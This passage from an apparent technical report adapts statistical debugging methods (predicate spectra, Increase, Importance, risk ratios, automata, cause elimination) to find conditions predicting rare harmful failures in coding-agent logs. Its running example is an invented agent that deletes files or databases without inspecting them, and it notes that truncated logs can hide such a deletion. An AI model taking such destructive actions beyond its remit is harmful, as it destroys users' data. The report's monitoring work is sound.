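A fixed vocabulary contains only the predicates its designers thought of, but language models can suggest more by comparing failures with successes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model summaries of high-scoring and low-scoring runs and asks for 10 to 20 testable differences, each stating which group shows more of it. The suggestions still need testing, since a model can find a difference between almost any two small groups of traces.

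The Insights Generator separates proposing hypotheses from testing them. Agents called Scouts explore samples of traces, typically 50 to 200, and suggest hypotheses. Each Investigator agent tests one hypothesis by having a cheaper model extract the relevant feature from the traces and comparing that feature across outcomes. Only hypotheses that an Investigator confirms go into the report. The extracted features stay in a shared table so other agents can reuse them. Any yes-or-no feature in that table is effectively a predicate.

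Manglik and colleagues ran the Insights Generator on 296 traces of spreadsheet tasks, 250 of expert-level exam questions and 236 of long professional tasks. In a separate experiment, they asked software engineers to improve a spreadsheet agent that solved 27.0% of unseen tasks. Six engineers with an Insights Generator report raised this to 57.4% on average, and six with a report from a simpler group of agents raised it to 43.2%. On the professional tasks, engineers made little difference with either report. With eight engineers in each group, the score went from 19.4% to 20.5% with the Insights Generator report and to 18.4% with the simpler system's report.

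Extracting features from each trace seems to be the most important part of the system. When a coding agent revised the professional-task agent using the full system's reports, the revised agent solved 34 of 144 tasks. Without the extraction tool, it solved 19, fewer than the roughly 31 that the unrevised agent solved. When any one of three other components was removed instead, the revised agent solved 30 to 32. Each figure comes from a single trial, but only the drop to 19 was larger than the usual variation between trials.

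A confirmed hypothesis can still be a poor predicate. One finding is that in 84% of the wrong answers for which an agent used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. This nearly restates the failure, because code with the right mathematics usually gives the right answer. The finding as quoted also omits the corresponding percentage for correct answers, which a developer would need to make predictions from it.

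A random sample of 200 traces from the invented collection has only about a 5% chance of containing any failures. The Scouts would need a sample with failures deliberately added, or they would propose hypotheses about ordinary behaviour.

### Learning automata from traces

An automaton is a map of the states a run can be in and the moves between them. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built one by first using rules to turn each message into an activity, usually the name of the tool called. They arranged the runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch, and then merged the points that follow the same activity. They then dropped any move that occurred only once, unless it was the only move out of its state. The resulting automaton has one state for each activity plus a starting state.

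Across twelve public datasets, the automata had between 7 and 43 states and took at most 110 milliseconds to build. They make it easy to write predicates about order, such as "the agent went straight from reading a configuration file to deleting a database." Another possible predicate is "the run contained a move that agents rarely make from that state."

Cho and colleagues tested whether information from the automaton predicts failure. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. How much of a run the automaton could replay did not predict failure (AUROC about 0.5), presumably because failures mostly consist of moves that successes also contain. A classifier that used what happened in each state and how unusual the moves were reached 0.94 on customer-service runs for a telecom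 company and 0.80 on runs of a coding agent. It reached 0.89 on the only dataset with safety labels, but about half of those runs were unsafe, so this is weak evidence about how well it would predict an action that occurs once in 4,000 runs.

The method also discards information that could matter for rare harm. Each state depends only on the last activity, so the automaton cannot distinguish a deletion that comes ten steps after a backup from one with no backup. The final clean-up could also remove a route to a harmful action if only one run took it.

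*ATLAS* (2026) has a language model sort raw commands and their outputs into categories, so nobody has to write rules. It then uses an older algorithm, Alergia, to learn an automaton with a probability for each transition. Cho and colleagues also tried Alergia, with their own activity labels, and it predicted failures less well than their simpler method on eight of nine datasets. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) turns a run into a graph and uses a model to check invariants, which are conditions that should hold in any sound run. The system uses broken invariants to explain one failure at a time, but "this invariant was broken" would also work as a predicate.

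### Predicates that are too coarse or too fine

A predicate doesn't help to predict failures if it is true of nearly every run, such as "the agent ran a command", or if it may be true of only one, such as "the agent deleted a database called orders_old at step 4". Duminică excluded both extremes by requiring each sequence of labels to occur in at least three failures and in no more than 75% of all runs. Sequences of two labels were too general, and sequences of five began to reflect the details of individual traces, so Duminică used sequences of three and four in the main analysis.

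The labels can also be too coarse. Duminică collected 186 runs of an agent on one programming task. Both the successful and the failed runs found the function that needed fixing, but they differed in the fix they submitted. The top-ranked sequence was "request, plan, act, failed check," which correctly indicates that something went wrong early. It doesn't show what was wrong with the fix, because the eight labels don't distinguish one attempt to write code from another.

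Cho and colleagues found that coarser activity labels usually made little difference to failure prediction, except when they left three or fewer kinds of activity. That result is for failure in general, but the important detail for a specific harm may be in a command's arguments. It is therefore safer to store the full command and derive several predicates from it, ranging from "deleted something" to "deleted a database outside the project folder." Many of these predicates will overlap, so a later step has to handle the redundancy.

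### Predicates recorded after the harm

In the example trace from the start of the report, the agent deletes a database and then creates an empty one. "The agent created an empty database" would probably score very well as a predicate, but it describes what happened after the deletion. A developer can exclude such predicates by ignoring everything after the harmful action, but successes have no harmful action to mark the cutoff. If the developer reads failures up to the deletion and successes to the end, a predicate has more chances to become true in the successes, so harmless habits can look protective. Cutting off both groups at the same kind of moment, such as just before the first command that changes a database, makes the comparison fairer.

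Duminică tested for this problem by using a language model to label whether the top-ranked sequence in each failed run contained the first mistake. For one framework, MetaGPT, the model labeled the sequence as containing it in 67 of 98 runs, compared with 15 of 98 for randomly chosen stretches of the same traces. The ranking was clearly better than chance, but it apparently missed the first mistake in nearly a third of the runs. No human checked the model's labels.

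### What the log leaves out

A trace may not contain the setting that matters. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes the permission mode with every event it passes to a user's own scripts, according to belljun3395's third-party guide, *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*. But a developer who relies on exported logs may have less information. Metrics, events and traces each have a separate switch, according to Anthropic's documentation. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Code's exported logs are off by default and omit prompts and tool arguments unless someone turns those on too.

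Logs can also be cut short. One of the event logs that Anthropic documents cuts each string in a tool's arguments after 512 characters and limits the arguments as a whole to about 4,000. If an agent writes a long script with a deletion near the end, a search of this log will not find the deletion. Because this happens to runs with long commands, the affected runs differ systematically from the rest. A predicate that depends on the missing text should count as unobserved in those runs, never as false. Comparing the failure rates of runs with and without missing text can also show whether the missing text is associated with failure.

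### Inconsistent annotation

When a model judges a predicate, its mistakes enter the spectrum as if they were correct. Suppose "the agent could not complete the task within its scope" is true of 10,000 runs in the invented collection, including 150 failures, for a failure rate of 1.5%. If the model recognises all of these but also wrongly marks 2% of the other runs, the predicate appears true in about 29,800 runs with 152 failures, and its apparent failure rate falls to 0.5%. The association with failure is still visible, but a less informative predicate with fewer labelling errors could now rank above this one.

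Uneven mistakes are worse than evenly spread ones, as they are with failure labels. A model that has seen an agent delete a database may conclude in hindsight that the task was impossible, but judge the task possible in a similar run that ended harmlessly. Showing the model only the part of the trace before the observation point prevents this. Accuracy can also vary with the source of the trace. A language model that checked a sample of Duminică's labelled traces judged the labels accurate for 98.3% of the failed MetaGPT traces, but for only 71.4% of the failed traces from HyperAgent, another framework.

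Requiring quotations makes annotations easier to check. When Manglik and colleagues audited the reports on spreadsheet tasks and exam questions, every cited trace existed, but only 62.0% of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41.2% in the exam reports matched the trace word for word. The rest may be fair paraphrases, though the auditors could not confirm that. A program can reject inexact quotations, as in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, but an annotation with an exact quotation can still have the wrong label.

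### The cost of reading every trace

Programs can check settings and most events across a million runs for very little money. Predicates about meaning need a model to read the text, and the price depends heavily on how long the traces are and how many questions the model must answer. An Insights Generator report cost $17 for the spreadsheet traces, $71 for the exam traces and $174 for the professional tasks, or about 6, 28 and 74 cents a trace. With a cheaper model, GLM-5.3 Flash, the reports cost $8, $18 and $19, and the judges preferred them to the originals.

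Observation points can reduce the cost much further. If a predicate's observation point is the first command that changes a database, the developer only has to pay for reading the 20,000 runs that contain such a command. At 5 cents a trace, that costs $1,000 instead of $50,000 for the whole invented collection. For predicates that apply to every run, the developer can read all the failures and a sample of the successes. Asking many questions in one pass and saving the answers also helps, because a predicate added later will otherwise require another pass.

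## Scoring how closely a predicate goes with failure

Once the spectrum is complete, each predicate's score can be calculated from a few counts using a formula. Researchers have proposed dozens of formulas, most of them for programs that fail often. When only one run in 4,000 fails, the choice of formula can determine which condition ranks first.

### The two-by-two table

For any predicate P, each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether P was true and whether the run failed. In the invented collection, suppose P is "the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first." P is true in 2,000 runs, and 120 of those runs failed.

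| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate true | F(P) = 120 | S(P) = 1,880 |
| Predicate not true | 130 | 997,870 |
| Total | NumF = 250 | NumS = 999,750 |

The second row mixes runs in which the agent inspected what it deleted with runs in which it deleted no file or folder at all. The four best-known formulas ignore this difference:

Tarantula = (F(P) ÷ NumF) ÷ (F(P) ÷ NumF + S(P) ÷ NumS)

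Ochiai = F(P) ÷ √(NumF × (F(P) + S(P)))

Jaccard = F(P) ÷ (NumF + S(P))

DStar = F(P)² ÷ (S(P) + NumF − F(P))

Tarantula began as a way to colour suspicious lines of source code. Jaccard and Ochiai come from botany and zoology, according to *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow* (Yoo, Xie and colleagues, 2014). DStar, a later formula, has an adjustable power in the numerator, usually set to two.

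Tarantula compares the share of failures and the share of successes in which the predicate is true. It gives 0.5 when the shares are equal and 1 when the predicate is true only in failures. It therefore favours conditions that are specific to failure, even if they cover only one failure.

Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failures in which the predicate is true and the failure rate among runs in which it is true, so it is high only when both are high. Jaccard is the number of failures in which the predicate is true divided by the number of runs that failed or had the predicate true. DStar divides the square of that same number of failures by the number of mismatches, which are successes with the predicate true and failures with it false. Squaring gives extra weight to covering many failures, and the score has no upper limit.

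### Three predicates to compare

Suppose now that the developer of the coding agent is considering these predicates:

- A: Automatic approval was on. Every run has this setting, and it was on in 300,000 runs, including 150 failures.
- B: The agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first. Agents deleted a file or folder in 20,000 runs, including 130 failures, and B is true in 2,000 of them, including 120 failures. The other 120 failures in the collection lost data in other ways, such as a command that emptied a database table.
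- C: An attempt to restore deleted data returned an error. Agents attempted a restore in 90 runs, all of them failures, and got an error in 80.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.667 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Ochiai | 0.017 | 0.170 | 0.566 |
| Jaccard | 0.0005 | 0.056 | 0.320 |
| DStar | 0.075 | 7.16 | 37.6 |

C ranks first under all four formulas, but it is an effect of the failure, since the agent tried to restore the data only after destroying it.

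### Failure, Context and Increase

Liblit and colleagues dealt with predicates like C by also counting the runs that reached the observation point. Write Fobs(P) and Sobs(P) for the failures and successes among those runs. Then

Failure(P) = F(P) ÷ (F(P) + S(P))

Context(P) = Fobs(P) ÷ (Fobs(P) + Sobs(P))

Increase(P) = Failure(P) − Context(P)

Failure is the failure rate among runs where the predicate is true. Context is the failure rate among all runs that reached the observation point. Liblit's lecture slides, also titled *Statistical Debugging*, describe Context as the background risk of failure that comes with reaching that point. Runs that never reached it affect neither number.

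| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.0005 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Context | 0.00025 | 0.0065 | 1 |
| Increase | 0.00025 | 0.0535 | 0 |

Every run that attempted a restore failed, so an error during the attempt doesn't make failure any more likely, and C is discarded. In his slides, Liblit calls such a predicate an "innocent bystander."

In the 2005 case studies, the researchers kept a predicate only if its Increase exceeded zero by a margin that allowed for chance. This left 537 of Rhythmbox's 857,384 predicates. A predicate that is always true when checked has an Increase of zero, so the same test would remove any setting that never varied in a collection of agent traces.

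This protection against after-effects depends on the observation point. If the developer recorded C as yes or no for every run, its Context would be the base rate and its Increase would be 0.99975. The broader predicate "the agent attempted a restore" also scores 0.99975 if the developer checks it in every run, and the restore itself is not its natural observation point. Increase removes C but not the restore attempt that leads to it, so the developer still has to cut off the traces before the harm.

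### Why a positive Increase compares two proportions

Increase is a difference between failure rates, but its sign answers a different question: is the predicate true more often in failures than in successes, among runs that reached the observation point? Liblit and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let a = F(P), b = S(P), c = Fobs(P) and d = Sobs(P). If none of the denominators is zero, each line below is equivalent to the next:

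Increase(P) > 0

a ÷ (a + b) > c ÷ (c + d)

a × (c + d) > c × (a + b)

a × d > b × c

a ÷ c > b ÷ d

For B, the last line compares 120 of 130 failures (92%) with 1,880 of 19,870 successes (9.5%). For A, it compares 60% with 30%. No success reached C's observation point, so C has no proportion for successes, and both sides of the fourth line are zero.

Because of this result, a developer can check whether Increase is above zero with a standard test for the difference between two proportions. The result also shows that the rarity of failures does not affect the sign of Increase. If the developer threw away 99% of the successes at random, A would still be true in 60% of failures and about 30% of successes, so its Increase would stay positive. But the size of the Increase would change a great deal.

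A second piece of algebra shows what else affects its size:

Increase(P) = share of observations where P is not true × (failure rate when true − failure rate when not true)

For A, this is 0.7 × (0.0005 − 0.000143), or 0.00025. A predicate that is true in 99% of the runs where it is observed can have an Increase of at most 0.01, however dangerous the condition is. The opposite predicate may then be more informative. For example, a strongly negative Increase for "automatic approval was off" would show that the few runs without automatic approval were unusually safe.

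### Balancing coverage and accuracy with Importance

Increase removes predicates with no predictive value, but it does not rank the rest usefully. Liblit and colleagues showed this with MOSS, a plagiarism detector in which they had planted bugs. Among the surviving predicates, the top one by number of failures covered was true in 5,045 of the 5,598 failures but also in 22,554 successes, and its Increase was only 0.007. The top predicate by Increase scored 0.935 and was never true in a success, but it covered only 23 failures.

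Their solution was the harmonic mean of Increase and a measure of coverage:

Importance(P) = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ Increase(P) + log NumF ÷ log F(P))

Importance is set to 0 if the formula involves division by zero. The harmonic mean is always closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so a predicate needs reasonably high values of both to score well. The logarithm reduces the advantage of covering a very large number of failures. On MOSS, the predicate with the highest Importance covered 1,585 failures and no successes, with an Increase of 0.824.

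The published counts give an Importance of about 0.84 for that predicate, 0.52 for the one that covered 23 failures and 0.014 for the one that covered 5,045. MOSS contained several bugs, so even the best predicate covered fewer than a third of the failures. To handle the rest, Liblit and colleagues removed the runs that the top predicate covered and repeated the ranking.

They also drew each predicate as a bar, called a bug thermometer. The bar's length showed how many runs the predicate was true in, on a logarithmic scale. Coloured bands showed Context and Increase, and white space at the end represented successes. The bar is easier to read than a single score because it shows whether a predicate ranks highly for its accuracy or its coverage.

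### How often a predicate holds within a run

All the scores so far count a predicate as true if it held at least once in a run. In *Statistical Debugging* (2006), Liu, Fei and colleagues point out that counting this way makes a predicate useless if it holds at least once in nearly every run. Their method, SOBER, instead uses the predicate's *evaluation bias*, the share of checks in a run at which it was true. A predicate that was true at 3 of 10 checks has an evaluation bias of 0.3.

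SOBER compares the average evaluation bias in failures, Y, with the average in successes, μ. It divides the difference by the amount of variation one would expect by chance:

Z = (Y − μ) ÷ (σ ÷ √m)

Here σ is the standard deviation among successes and m is the number of failures. The final score is log(σ ÷ (√m × φ(Z))), where φ(Z) is the height of the standard bell curve at Z. The score is high when the average for failures would be very unlikely if failures behaved like successes.

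Their example is a text-replacement program with part of an "if" condition missing. In 130 failing runs, the remaining part of the condition was true at 90% of checks on average, compared with 30% in 5,412 passing runs. That gives a Z of 24.5 and a score of 297, and the predicate ranked first. Its Increase was only 0.0104, because the remaining part was true at least once in almost every run, failing or passing.

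Liu and colleagues compared SOBER with the 2005 method on 130 programs, each with one fault that researchers had inserted by hand. A developer who started from the top five predicates and examined up to 10% of the code would have found 68 of the faults with SOBER and 52 with the 2005 method. The 2005 method did better when the developer started from only the top one or two.

For agents, SOBER is better suited to repeated behavior than to single events. Suppose nearly every run contains a command that returns an error, but errors make up 40% of commands in failures and 10% in successes. SOBER would detect the difference, while Increase would be close to zero. But one reckless deletion among 200 commands changes the evaluation bias by only half a percentage point, even if it causes the harm. A setting such as A is fixed for the whole run, so its evaluation bias is always 0 or 1, and SOBER adds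 no information beyond whether the predicate was true.

SOBER also does badly with predicates that few runs reach. Liu and colleagues assign an evaluation bias of 0.5 to any run that never checks the predicate. No successful run in the invented collection attempted a restore, so every success would have exactly 0.5 for C. If each agent tried to restore the data once, the average for failures would be 0.64. Dividing the difference by a standard deviation of zero makes the score infinite, and the after-effect returns to the top of the list. A developer could avoid this by leaving out runs that never check the predicate, but then C would have no successes to compare with.

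FAMAS, the system from Ge and colleagues that repeats a failed task, also uses counts within runs. It reduces an action's contribution each time the action recurs in a run, then gives extra weight to actions repeated in the failure under study. Without these adjustments, 43 of 184 top-ranked actions were correct, down from 54. Repetition therefore seems informative for agents, at least when the runs compared are attempts at the same task.

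### What a low base rate does to the scores

The share of runs that failed in the 2005 case studies ranged from about 7% to 61%. Even the lowest rate, for the image program EXIF, is about 270 times the base rate in the invented collection. With failures that common, a good predicate could have an Increase of 0.8 or more. That is on a similar scale to coverage, so Importance could balance the two.

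When one run in 4,000 fails, Importance no longer balances Increase against coverage. A has an Increase of 0.00025 and a coverage score of 0.91. Its Importance, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.0005, almost exactly twice the Increase, so coverage hardly affects it. B's Importance is 0.101, again mostly because of its Increase. B scores about 200 times as high as A even though A covers 30 more failures.

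A could never have a high Importance. There are only 250 failures, so a condition that is true in 300,000 runs can have a failure rate of at most 0.083%. Even if automatic approval had been on in every failure, A's Importance would be about 0.0012 and its thermometer would be 99.95% white.

Conditions that cover very few failures gain the most. Suppose six runs used a project with an unusual name, and three of them failed. The Importance of "the project had this name" would be about 0.28, nearly three times that of B, although it covers only three failures and B covers 120. The association may well be real, since three failures in six runs would be unlikely by chance at this base rate. But a developer who wanted to prevent most of the harm would do better to start with B.

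Low base rates affect the older formulas in different ways. Tarantula uses only the shares of failures and successes in which the predicate is true, so A would score 0.667 at any base rate. Ochiai includes the failure rate, which makes A's score very low. *Kulczynski2*, the formula that FAMAS builds on, takes the ordinary average of the two shares in Ochiai:

Kulczynski2 = ½ × (F(P) ÷ NumF + F(P) ÷ (F(P) + S(P)))

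The scores are 0.300 for A, 0.270 for B and 0.660 for C. A scores higher than B even though runs with B fail 120 times as often as runs with A. The failure rate adds so little to either average that A's wider coverage gives it the higher score.

Several of these scores also depend on how many successes the developer keeps. To save money, a developer might read all 250 failures but only a random 1% of successes. This sampling alone would raise A's Increase from 0.00025 to about 0.023. It would also raise B's Ochiai score from 0.170 to 0.644, above C's, which would stay at 0.566. Counting each sampled success as 100 runs restores the original scores, apart from sampling error.

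### Ratios instead of differences

When failures are rare, dividing one failure rate by another is more natural than subtracting them. The *risk ratio* is the failure rate when the predicate is true divided by the failure rate when it is observed but not true. The *odds ratio* replaces each failure rate with the odds of failure, which are failures divided by successes. Unlike Tarantula or Ochiai, both ratios can be calculated from only the runs that reached the observation point.

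| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when true | 0.05% | 6% | 100% |
| Failure rate when observed but not true | 0.014% | 0.056% | 100% |
| Risk ratio | 3.5 | 108 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 3.5 | 115 | undefined |

The risk ratio removes C, as Increase does, but it also makes A's association visible. A risk ratio of 3.5 is easier to interpret than an Increase of 0.00025, and a developer would probably take it more seriously.

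The two ratios are almost equal when failures are rare in both groups. They differ more for B because 6% of the runs with B fail. The risk ratio is easier to explain, but the odds ratio is more convenient when the developer has kept only a sample of the successes. Keeping 1% of successes multiplies the odds of failure in both groups by about 100, so A's odds ratio stays at 3.5 apart from sampling error. Its risk ratio falls slightly, to about 3.4, unless the developer reweights the runs.

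Both ratios become unstable when the comparison group contains few failures. B's comparison group has 10 failures. With five, B's risk ratio would be 216, and with none it would be infinite. When a cell of the table is zero, a common remedy is to add a half to every cell before calculating the odds ratio. For C, this gives an odds ratio of 7.7 even though there are no successes to compare with. It is safer to report that the data cannot support a comparison.

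Ratios also ignore coverage. The project name that occurred in six runs has a risk ratio of about 2,000. One way to bring coverage back in is to count *excess failures*, the failures beyond what one would expect at the comparison group's rate:

Excess failures = F(P) − (F(P) + S(P)) × failure rate when observed but not true

This gives 107 for A, 119 for B, 0 for C and 3 for the project name. Unlike Importance, the excess count gives A and B similar scores, which seems right given how many failures each covers. But it can rank very broad conditions too highly. If half of all runs were long and 240 of the failures were among them, "the run was long" would have 230 excess failures but explain little. Showing the risk ratio next to the excess count would help a developer spot both narrow and vague predicates. Turning off automatic approval might not prevent 107 failures, since the setting may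 just be more common in risky work.

### Whether one formula is best

Experiments have not established which formula is best. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, conclude from earlier research that the ranking of formulas depends on the programs and the evaluation method. For example, *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compares 18 formulas on 369 errors. Formulas designed for programs with a single bug did best as a group, but Kulczynski2 did best on real errors.

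In *A theoretical analysis of the risk evaluation formulas for spectrum-based fault localization*, Xie, Chen and colleagues developed a mathematical way to compare formulas without running experiments. Under their definition, one formula is better than another only if it never makes the developer examine more code before reaching the fault, whatever the program, fault or set of tests. Yoo and colleagues used this definition to prove that no formula is better than all the others.

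The proof assumes that the program has one fault, that it behaves deterministically, and that a statement can only cause a failure by being executed. Every failing test must then execute the faulty statement. A *maximal* formula, one that no other formula beats, must therefore rank every statement executed in all failures above every statement that isn't. Tarantula isn't maximal, because it can give a very high score to a statement executed in few failures and no successes.

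Maximal formulas can still differ in how they order the statements that appear in all failures. One called Naish2 puts those with fewer successes first, while ranking by F(P) alone leaves them tied. Naish2 can rank a harmless statement above a faulty one, because the faulty statement may run in many passing tests without causing a failure while the harmless one happens to run in fewer. For any two formulas that order these statements differently, Yoo and colleagues show how to construct one set of tests on which the first ranks the fault lower and another on which the second does. The same is possible when one formula leaves tied the statements that the other separates. No maximal formula can therefore be best in every case.

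The result also rules out a universally best formula for agents. Such a formula would have to win in the simple setting of the proof as well as in more complicated ones. The case for choosing a maximal formula does not carry over, however, because a collection of agent failures can have many causes and no single condition has to appear in all of them. Naish2 shows the problem:

Naish2 = F(P) − S(P) ÷ (NumS + 1)

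The second term is always less than one, so the formula ranks predicates by the number of failures they cover and uses successes only to break ties. A scores about 149.7, B 120.0 and C 80. If every run contained at least one command, "the agent ran a command" would score about 249 and come first.

*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) derives two maximal formulas from assumptions about how faults behave. It assumes that executing the faulty line causes a failure with probability p and that no failure occurs otherwise. The resulting rankings match those of Naish1, which is equivalent to Naish2. As p approaches zero, the ranking depends only on whether a line appears in every failure, because successes that executed it are no longer evidence against it. For rare agent failures, this is a reason not to dismiss a condition merely because most runs with it succeed. A very large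 number of successes can still be evidence against it, since even with a small p, some of those runs would be expected to fail.

The limited evidence from agents suggests that most standard formulas perform about equally well when failures are common. Ge and colleagues tested five of them in FAMAS. Ochiai, Jaccard, DStar and Kulczynski2 each ranked the correct action first in 21 to 22% of the 184 failures, compared with 29% for the formula Ge and colleagues adapted and only 2% for Tarantula. They attribute Tarantula's low score mainly to tasks on which no repeat succeeded, which left it with no successes to compare. Ties probably contributed too, since Tarantula gives exactly 1.0 to any action that never occurs in a success, and the study counted a tie for first place as a miss.

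Better data may improve the ranking more than a better formula. Smytzek and Zeller tested five formulas on 310 Python bugs, 72% of which had only one failing run. They weighted the scores by features such as variable values, using a model trained on each bug's own runs. This ranked the faulty line first in 16.1% of cases, up from 15.3%, but random weights did at least as well. With one failing run, many features separated it from the passing runs equally well, so it was impossible to tell from the runs which features mattered. A model trained on bugs from other projects raised the figure to 29.0%. A developer who has already diagnosed some agent failures could similarly check which scores would have ranked the known causes near the top.

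## Separating several causes and finding combined conditions

The 250 failures in the invented collection probably have several causes. In that case, a single ranked list of predicates can hide most of the causes, whichever formula produced the scores.

### How one ranking hides causes

The first problem is that many predicates describe the same event in slightly different ways, so they get similar scores and fill the top of the list. Liblit and colleagues ranked the predicates for the plagiarism detector MOSS by Importance, a score that balances accuracy against coverage. Each of the top six was true in 1,573 to 1,585 failures and in no successes. These six almost certainly described one bug, and predicates for other bugs appeared only further down.

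Some predicates predict failures from many different causes. Liblit and colleagues call them *super-bug predictors*. Their example is a long command line, because a user who sets many options is more likely to reach unusual code and trigger one of several bugs. A long run could be a similar predictor for agents, but length is also related to task difficulty. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 runs in which the link between length and failure reversed after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

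Other predicates cover only a special case of one cause. These *sub-bug predictors* can be extremely accurate, but they may lead a developer to fix only the special case. Liblit and colleagues still found them useful when they covered a good share of a bug's failures.

### Removing one cause at a time

Their solution imitates a programmer who fixes the most important bug and then looks at what still fails:

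1. Rank the predicates by Importance.
2. Take the top predicate and discard every run in which it is true.
3. Recalculate the scores on the remaining runs and repeat, until the failures or the useful predicates run out.

To see the effect, add two predicates to B, "the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first," which is true in 2,000 runs and 120 failures:

- D: The agent deleted a file or folder without first listing its contents. D is true in 2,100 runs, including 119 failures. B is also true in 1,980 of those runs and 118 of those failures.
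- E: The agent ran a database migration script without reading it. Agents ran such scripts in 5,000 runs, including 60 failures, and E is true in 1,000 of them, including 50 failures. B is true in none of the 5,000.

Suppose the developer also ignores predicates that initially cover fewer than ten failures, such as the project name that occurred in only six runs. B then ranks first. Discarding B's 2,000 runs leaves 998,000 runs, including 130 failures.

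| Predicate | Importance at the start | Importance after choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.101 | Removed |
| D | 0.095 | 0 |
| E | 0.072 | 0.073 |

D is left with 120 runs and one failure, and its score drops to zero. E is unaffected and moves to the top. Choosing E next leaves 997,000 runs and 80 failures that need another explanation.

The developer doesn't need to sort the failures by cause beforehand. Choosing a slightly poor predicate at one step does limited damage, because a predicate that covers different failures will come up later.

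Liblit and colleagues prove that if the candidate predicates cover at least one failure from every bug, the predicates the algorithm selects will too. This guarantee is weak because a single very broad predicate could cover one failure from every bug. If 240 of the 250 failures were long runs, for example, choosing "the run was long" would satisfy the guarantee for nearly any set of causes but leave only ten failures to analyse. The algorithm is unlikely to choose such a broad predicate because its Importance score would be very low.

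The discarded predicates are still worth keeping. For each selected predicate, Liblit and colleagues provide an *affinity list* of the others, ordered by how much their scores fall when the selected predicate's runs are removed. D would be near the top of B's list. In the music player Rhythmbox, the second selected predicate didn't help by itself, but the researchers used its affinity list to find the bug.

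### Discarding runs or relabelling them

Liblit and colleagues describe three ways to treat the runs in which the chosen predicate is true. They used the first.

| Treatment | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Discard all of them | Leaving out these runs approximates a program in which the bug does not occur |
| Discard the failures and keep the successes | The bug did not show itself in the successes, so they represent correct behaviour |
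| Relabel the failures as successes | After a fix, these runs would look much the same but end well |

The choice hardly matters for B, which is true in only 1,880 of almost a million successes. It matters much more for a broad predicate such as A, "automatic approval was on," which is true in 300,000 runs, including 150 failures. If the developer chooses A and discards every run where it is true, 700,000 runs remain, including 100 failures. Automatic approval is off in all of them, so the setting can't affect any later score.

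If the developer discards only A's failures, the 299,850 successes with automatic approval on stay in the data. "Automatic approval was off" is now true in every remaining failure but in only 70% of successes, so its Increase becomes positive, even though it was the safer setting in the original data. Relabelling those failures instead raises its Increase slightly more. Liblit and colleagues prove that, just after the algorithm selects a predicate, the Increase of its opposite is always zero under the first treatment, at least as high under the second and highest under the third.

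However, a positive score for the opposite predicate can reflect a real cause. Agents might delete data recklessly when nobody has to approve their commands, while other failures happen because users approve commands without reading them. Each approval setting would then predict a different cause of failure, and the first treatment would hide one of them. The first treatment is probably still the better default for agents, because it compares the remaining failures with successes under the same condition. A developer who tries the other treatments should keep predicates whose Increase is negative in the first round, since it may turn positive later.

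### The MOSS experiment

To test whether elimination separates causes correctly, Liblit and colleagues planted nine bugs in MOSS. Six were old bugs that MOSS's developers had already fixed, and three were variations on those, added to test whether the method could tell similar bugs apart. The researchers ran the program about 32,000 times and separately recorded which bugs occurred in each run. 5,598 of those runs failed.

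The program had 202,998 predicates. Requiring an Increase reliably above zero left 2,740, and elimination reduced these to 21. The first eight included a strong predictor for each of seven bugs, plus a second predictor for a special case of bug 1. The top predicate was true in 1,585 failures with its bug. The predictor for the rarest of the seven bugs was true in 144 failures with that bug but still ranked eighth. A near-duplicate of the top predicate fell from second to sixteenth.

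The other two bugs had no strong predictor. Bug 8 did not occur in any run. Bug 7, which wrote past the end of a buffer, occurred but never caused a crash or wrong output. Every failed run that contained it also contained another bug. The algorithm therefore found predictors for all the bugs that caused failures in the data.

The last 13 predicates on the list revealed no new bugs. Their scores had dropped sharply since the first ranking, so an engineer could have guessed where to stop without already knowing the bugs. In two of the other programs, the algorithm selected two predicates for a single bug, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean many causes.

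The experiment is good evidence that elimination can separate causes when many runs fail, as about 18% did here. However, the researchers themselves judged whether each predicate would lead an engineer to the bug.

### Logistic regression on the same program

Logistic regression is a more familiar way to relate many conditions to one outcome. It gives each predicate a weight and combines the weights to predict whether a run fails. The version Liblit and colleagues used in earlier work adds a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving a short list of predicates.

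On MOSS, none of the ten predicates with the largest weights described a whole bug well. Six tested whether the command line was longer than some number between 20 and 28, and the other four were special cases of bug 1. Liblit and colleagues attribute the first group to the penalty, which limits the model to a few predicates and so favors ones that cover failures from many bugs. The model then adds special cases because they predict small groups of failures very accurately.

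A model like this might still predict failures well, but its largest weights don't reliably identify the causes. The linear model of agent behaviour in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* could have the same problem, particularly if some of the behaviours are more common in long runs.

### Planting causes in agent runs

A similar test for agents would be more informative than asking a model to judge the resulting reports. Manglik and colleagues had a model check the findings in their Insights Generator reports against the cited traces, then removed the findings it rated unsupported. The judges preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 comparisons, which suggests they rewarded the number of findings even when some were unsupported.

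Researchers have planted faults in agent runs, mostly to test methods that explain one failure at a time. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes 550 synthetic failures, each with a bug at a known step. It also describes a check that removing the bug prevents the error. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) planted causes in a simulated payment system, starting with cases that the agent handled correctly and adding lost or delayed messages until it lost money. Some losses needed only one fault, some needed two together, and some could be caused by either of two faults alone.

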